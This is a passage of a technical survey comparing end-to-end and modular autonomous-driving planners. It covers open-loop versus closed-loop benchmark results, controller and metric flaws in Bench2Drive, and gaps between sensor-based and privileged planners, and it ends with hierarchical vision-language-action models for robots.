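| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planning with tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Full UniAD | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Comparing the first and last versions best isolates the effect of architecture. Both learn the same tasks from the same recordings, but only UniAD feeds the results of one task into the next, and its collision rate is less than half the other's. The planning-only version differs in more ways, since it has a smaller network and learns from fewer labels.

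Most of the improvement comes with the occupancy forecast. Some of it may be due to the final adjustment, which uses conventional optimization rather than learning. In a separate test, that adjustment reduced the average collision rate from 0.73 to 0.53 percent but increased the path's distance from the human driver's from 1.07 to 1.15 meters.

The intermediate tasks also take time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) measured 465 milliseconds for one pass through UniAD, and the intermediate tasks took 72 percent of that. A model without them took 138 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels 9.3 meters in 465 milliseconds and 2.8 meters in 138 milliseconds.

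### What open-loop tests reward

All of UniAD's planning results came from open-loop tests, which compare a system's planned path with the path a human driver took. The system never moves the car, so its mistakes don't affect what it observes next, as they would in a closed-loop test. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test.

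Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed how little an open-loop score can mean. Almost three quarters of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. They trained a small network that received the car's own speed, acceleration, heading and driving command, but no camera images. They also measured how often each planned path crossed the edge of the road:

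| Planner | Distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Simple camera model without intermediate tasks | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |

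On the two usual measures, the network with no view of the road did at least as well as UniAD. Li and colleagues then gave blank images to VAD, a related system. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they instead set the car's speed input to 100 m/s, the paths became highly impractical.

Hu and colleagues presented it as a strength of UniAD that the planned path could stay reasonable when the tracking module missed an object. But the path may have stayed reasonable because the planner barely depended on the tracking. People can inspect the intermediate results of such a system, but if the planner ignores the list of nearby cars, a correct list is no evidence that the plan is sound.

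The road-edge measure is more favorable to intermediate tasks. With cameras alone, UniAD's paths crossed the edge less than half as often as the simple model's, perhaps because UniAD learns to map the road. However, the simple model also used smaller images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mapping.

Data errors also complicated comparisons with older systems. Hu and colleagues reported that UniAD's planned paths were about half as far from the human path as those of an earlier planner, ST-P3. Li and colleagues found that ST-P3's published code used partly incorrect recordings in both training and evaluation.

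### Rules that drive well and predict badly

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in both kinds of test using nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan gives every planner a detailed map and the true position and speed of each road user, so differences in the scores come from planning, not state estimation.

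Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, works in five steps:

1. It searches the map for lanes along the route and follows their center line.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
4. It simulates four seconds of each path and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort.
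5. It chooses the path with the highest score, or brakes hard if that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues tested the planners in 1,118 scenarios. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores in the table come from tests in which other vehicles reacted to the car:

| Planner | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 |
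| Intelligent Driver Model (older rules) | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 83 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned correction) | 92 | 84 |

The two tests rank the planners in almost opposite orders. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it received no information about other road users. It could predict what a human driver would do from the car's recent motion and the center line. When it drove, small errors moved the car away from positions in the training data, and in one example the car eventually left the road. In that example, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road.

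PDM-Hybrid shows how separate open-loop prediction and driving are as skills. Its learned part changes the path only beyond the first two seconds. This correction doubled the open-loop score but did not affect how the car drove, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds. PDM-Hybrid did well on both measures, and a preliminary version won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

These results do not show that rule-based planners are better than learned ones in general. The planner's scoring rules closely resembled the benchmark's own, which gave it an advantage. It also received perfect information, and its simple forecasts might work less well with noisy estimates. The emergency brake relies on the same forecast as the rest of the planner, so both could miss the danger if a pedestrian suddenly turns toward the car's path. An independent authorizer should avoid this kind of common-cause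 failure.

### When the controller does the driving

Closed-loop tests can mislead too. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the benchmark's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

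Most models in these tests output a path, and a conventional controller turns it into steering and braking. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the benchmark's default controller often discarded the model's steering. The controller calculated one angle toward the model's path and another toward the next point on the route, then used the route angle if it was smaller or the tracking error was large. In some scenarios, it used the route angle in more than half of all frames.

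They ran UniAD and VAD on ten routes with and without this behavior. They also tested a baseline that ignored all sensor data and drove toward the route points at a constant 5 m/s:

| Setup | UniAD | VAD | No sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default controller | 53.4 | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| Controller keeps the model's steering | 19.8 | 52.5 | – |
| Route points also spaced as in training | 26.1 | 59.3 | – |

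With the default controller, UniAD looked slightly better than VAD. Without it, UniAD's score fell by almost two thirds and it completed none of the ten routes without an infraction. Ten routes are too few for a precise comparison, but a 34-point difference is hard to dismiss. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD perceived and predicted well but that its planner made little use of the results. This fits the earlier finding about VAD and blank images, although VAD did much better in this test.

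The fault was in the interface between components. The controller was meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but it could also cancel a sharp swerve around an obstacle by replacing it with the gentler angle toward the route. The spacing of the route points was also mismatched. In training, the next point was usually about 5 meters ahead, but in the tests it was roughly ten times as far away and moved forward in large jumps.

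The benchmark's comfort score was also flawed, because it counted comfortable one-second intervals and every interval in a stationary car counted as comfortable. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. Measuring comfort per meter instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

Other details of the method can change a score as much as a new architecture might. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the model Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 or 73.9, depending on how the rules treated slow driving. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many older models learned from a weaker expert driver than newer ones did, and that the test routes run through towns that also appear in the training data.

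### Driving with the true state and with sensors

The cleanest way to measure the effect of estimation errors would be to run one planner twice, first with the true state and then with an estimate from sensors. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, provide something close to this. They compare rule-based experts, which receive the true state from the simulator, with a learned model that imitates an expert using cameras, lidar and radar. By their account, the model, TransFuser v6, was the best published on the three closed-loop benchmarks below, and it outscored the previous best on Bench2Drive by about 8 points. The experts in the table are LEAD for the first two tests and an older one, PDM-Lite, for Town13:

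| Test | Average route length | Sensor-based model | Expert with the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 150 m | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Longest6 v2 | 2 km | 62 | 73 |
| Town13, a town left out of training | 12.4 km | 3.5 | 36.3 |

The gap looks negligible on short routes and enormous on long ones, partly because of how the score works. Suppose that a car hits another vehicle once every 4 kilometers on average and makes no other mistakes. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, so the average score over a route of L kilometers is

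100 · e^(−0.4L/4).

The same car would score 98.5 on routes of 150 meters, 82 on routes of 2 kilometers and 29 on routes of 12.4 kilometers. A car can therefore score high on Bench2Drive with a collision rate that nobody would accept on a real road. The success rate, which counts only routes without any infraction, shows a larger difference on the same short routes, with 86.8 percent for the model and 96.6 percent for the expert.

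The unfamiliar town also hurt the model's performance. When its training included Town13, its distance-adjusted score rose from 4.0 to 14.7, still far below the expert's 58.5.

Some of the gap comes from planning rather than estimation, because the expert plans by rules and the model learned by imitation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to imitation, which lets small errors accumulate and does not teach a car to recover after leaving its route. Two of their other comparisons help separate the causes.

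Adding lidar to a camera-only version of the model raised its score on Longest6 v2 from 43 to 52. The expert scored 73, so better sensing closed about 9 points of the 30-point gap. That figure is rough because the lidar version's scores varied by about 7 points between training runs. On Bench2Drive, lidar raised the score from 91.6 to 94.7, which closed more than half of a much smaller gap.

In the other comparison, the expert had less information. PDM-Lite reacts to road users that a car's cameras could not see, and it relies on their exact speeds. The LEAD expert ignores road users outside the camera's view, slows down in darkness and heavy rain, and keeps a larger margin when turning across oncoming traffic. It still scored 73 on Longest6 v2, the same as PDM-Lite, although it completed 93 percent of each route on average, compared with 100 percent for PDM-Lite. Losing information about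 hidden objects therefore had little effect on a cautious planner. However, the test leaves out ordinary perception errors, because the LEAD expert still received the exact position of everything in view.

These changes made the expert a much better teacher. A model cannot learn why an expert braked if the reason was a pedestrian hidden from its cameras. Nguyen and colleagues changed one thing at a time in several tests on Longest6 v2, which shows how architecture compares with other causes:

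| Change | What it affects | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that rely on what the car can see | Training data | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| A late bottleneck in the network removed | Architecture | 34.1 | 40.7 |
| Three route points instead of one | Route information | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Lidar added to cameras | Sensors | 43 | 52 |
| A larger image-processing network | Model size | 57 | 62 |

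The first three tests used a smaller set of demonstrations than the last two, so the gains don't add up to a single total. The largest gain came from better demonstrations, with the architecture and the amount of data held fixed. The architectural change also helped substantially. It removed a small stage near the end of the network where the next route point had so much influence that the car would steer toward it even when something was in the way. This change didn't separate or merge estimation and planning.

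Real recordings show a similar gap. NAVSIM v2 scores a four-second plan from a recorded scene, then scores the planner again from synthetic views near where that plan would have taken the car. A camera-only version of the model scored 31.4, while a planner with the true state scored 51.3. A small network that received only the car's own motion scored 12.7, so the images clearly matter on this benchmark. Guan and colleagues warn that other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the car, so it is a useful substitute for closed-loop tests but not equivalent to them.

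### Cars on public roads

Companies have put several of these designs on the road. Tesla uses an end-to-end system, and Mobileye combines several components in what it calls a compound system. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end stack beside a classical safety stack, which resembles the Simplex arrangement of a capable controller and a simpler backup. Waymo validates its learned driver separately. These descriptions can become outdated quickly. In 2023, for example, Hu and colleagues grouped products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as examples of one shared network with separate outputs for each task.

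A lower crash rate does not show that a company's design is safer, because the companies' fleets drive in different places. Suppose design A has one crash per million miles on highways and five in cities, while design B has two on highways and six in cities. If A does 90 percent of its driving in cities and B only 10 percent, A's overall rate is 4.6 crashes per million miles and B's is 2.4, even though A is safer on both kinds of road.

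Supervision also affects the figures, because a human driver who is ready to take over prevents some of the system's mistakes from becoming crashes. In a driverless car, remote staff may help instead. The fleets differ in their sensors, maps and training data. Each company also changes its software often, so a year's figures may combine many versions.

Serious crashes are so rare that chance can also affect comparisons between designs. If two designs are equally safe and their fleets have 50 serious crashes in total over equal distances, the split will be 20 to 30 or more uneven about one time in five.

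A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning two designs to identical cars on the same routes. Crash rates still would not show which component failed. The investigations of the Uber and Cruise crashes could show this because they reconstructed the output of each part of the software. Crash rates also would not test Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that separate subsystems can back each other up. That depends on how often the subsystems fail together, including when nothing is in the car's way and no crash follows.

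Companies also publish few details, which limits what outside researchers can compare. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey when too little information had been published for a comparison. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, proposes 12 yes-or-no criteria for choosing a design and applies them to ten published systems. The recommendations fully or partly matched the actual design in seven of them. This result measures how well the criteria predict engineers' choices, but not whether those choices led to better driving.

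### From instructions to robot movements

In robot manipulation, many researchers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations in which a person controls a robot.

Such a model can produce movements in several ways. It can divide each range of movement into small steps and treat each step like a word. Dividing 10 centimeters into 256 steps, for example, gives a precision of about 0.4 millimeters. Another method, flow matching, starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until they form a smooth motion. *VECTOR-Drive* uses flow matching to produce a car's path. Some driving models write coordinates as ordinary text, which Guan and colleagues consider computationally demanding and awkward for precise control.

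A flat model maps images and an instruction directly to movements. This can work for moving a sponge, but "clean the kitchen" requires many steps, and the right next step depends on what the robot has already done. A hierarchical design therefore adds a high-level planner that chooses the next step, such as "pick up the plate". A low-level policy then turns that step into movements.

The two levels can be separate models or a single one. Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot uses one model to choose the steps and another to carry them out. The company's π0.5 uses a single model that first writes the next step and then produces the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 pairs a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model. In the terms used for LLM agents, all three systems separate functions, but π0.5 does so within one component.

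A hierarchy can help in part because the high-level planner can detect a failure and try again. Suppose a job has five steps, and the low-level policy succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. Without retries, it completes the job 77 percent of the time. If the planner detects every failure and retries each failed step once, the rate rises to 99 percent. If it detects only half of the failures, the rate is 88 percent. Much of the benefit of hierarchical planning therefore depends on state estimation, because the planner has to detect whether the plate is in the robot's hand.

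The high-level planner usually learns from demonstrations with a label for each step, and those labels could also improve a flat model, so researchers have to hold the training data fixed to find out whether the hierarchy itself helps. They could train a flat model on the same labels and compare it with the hierarchical one, or train a hierarchical model and switch off its high-level step when the robot runs. If the hierarchical model did just as well without that step, the benefit would have come from the labels and not from planning in separate steps.

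Guan and colleagues recommend similar tests for driving models that use language. They distinguish language that helps during training, language that guides the car as it drives, and language that only explains a decision. One system they describe, DiMA, transfers a language model's knowledge to an image-based planner, so the language model is no longer needed in the car. They also warn that a model's explanation may not match its action. A written step such as "yield to the cyclist" helps a person or a monitor only if the car then yields.

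Results described earlier suggest that both structure and data matter. DeepSeek's success at text-based household tasks nearly doubled when Oota and colleagues enforced a hierarchical plan, although the hierarchy also involved extra calls to the model. π0.5 did far better at moving a sponge when Huang and colleagues changed only its demonstrations. Researchers comparing two robot systems with different demonstrations could easily mistake a gain from the data for one from the architecture.

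Most of these hierarchies separate planning from motor control but do not address authorization. If the high-level planner outputs "open the medicine cabinet", the low-level policy tries to open it. No independent component checks whether the person who gave the instruction is allowed to have the medicine. The planner may have learned to refuse some requests, but then the same component handles both planning and authorization.

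The written step is a convenient place for a permission check. An authorizer could compare "open the medicine cabinet" with the household's rules before the low-level policy starts, which would be much harder with a flat model that outputs only joint movements. But the same written step can lead to many different movements, including one that hits someone with the cabinet door, so a safety filter would still have to check the movements.
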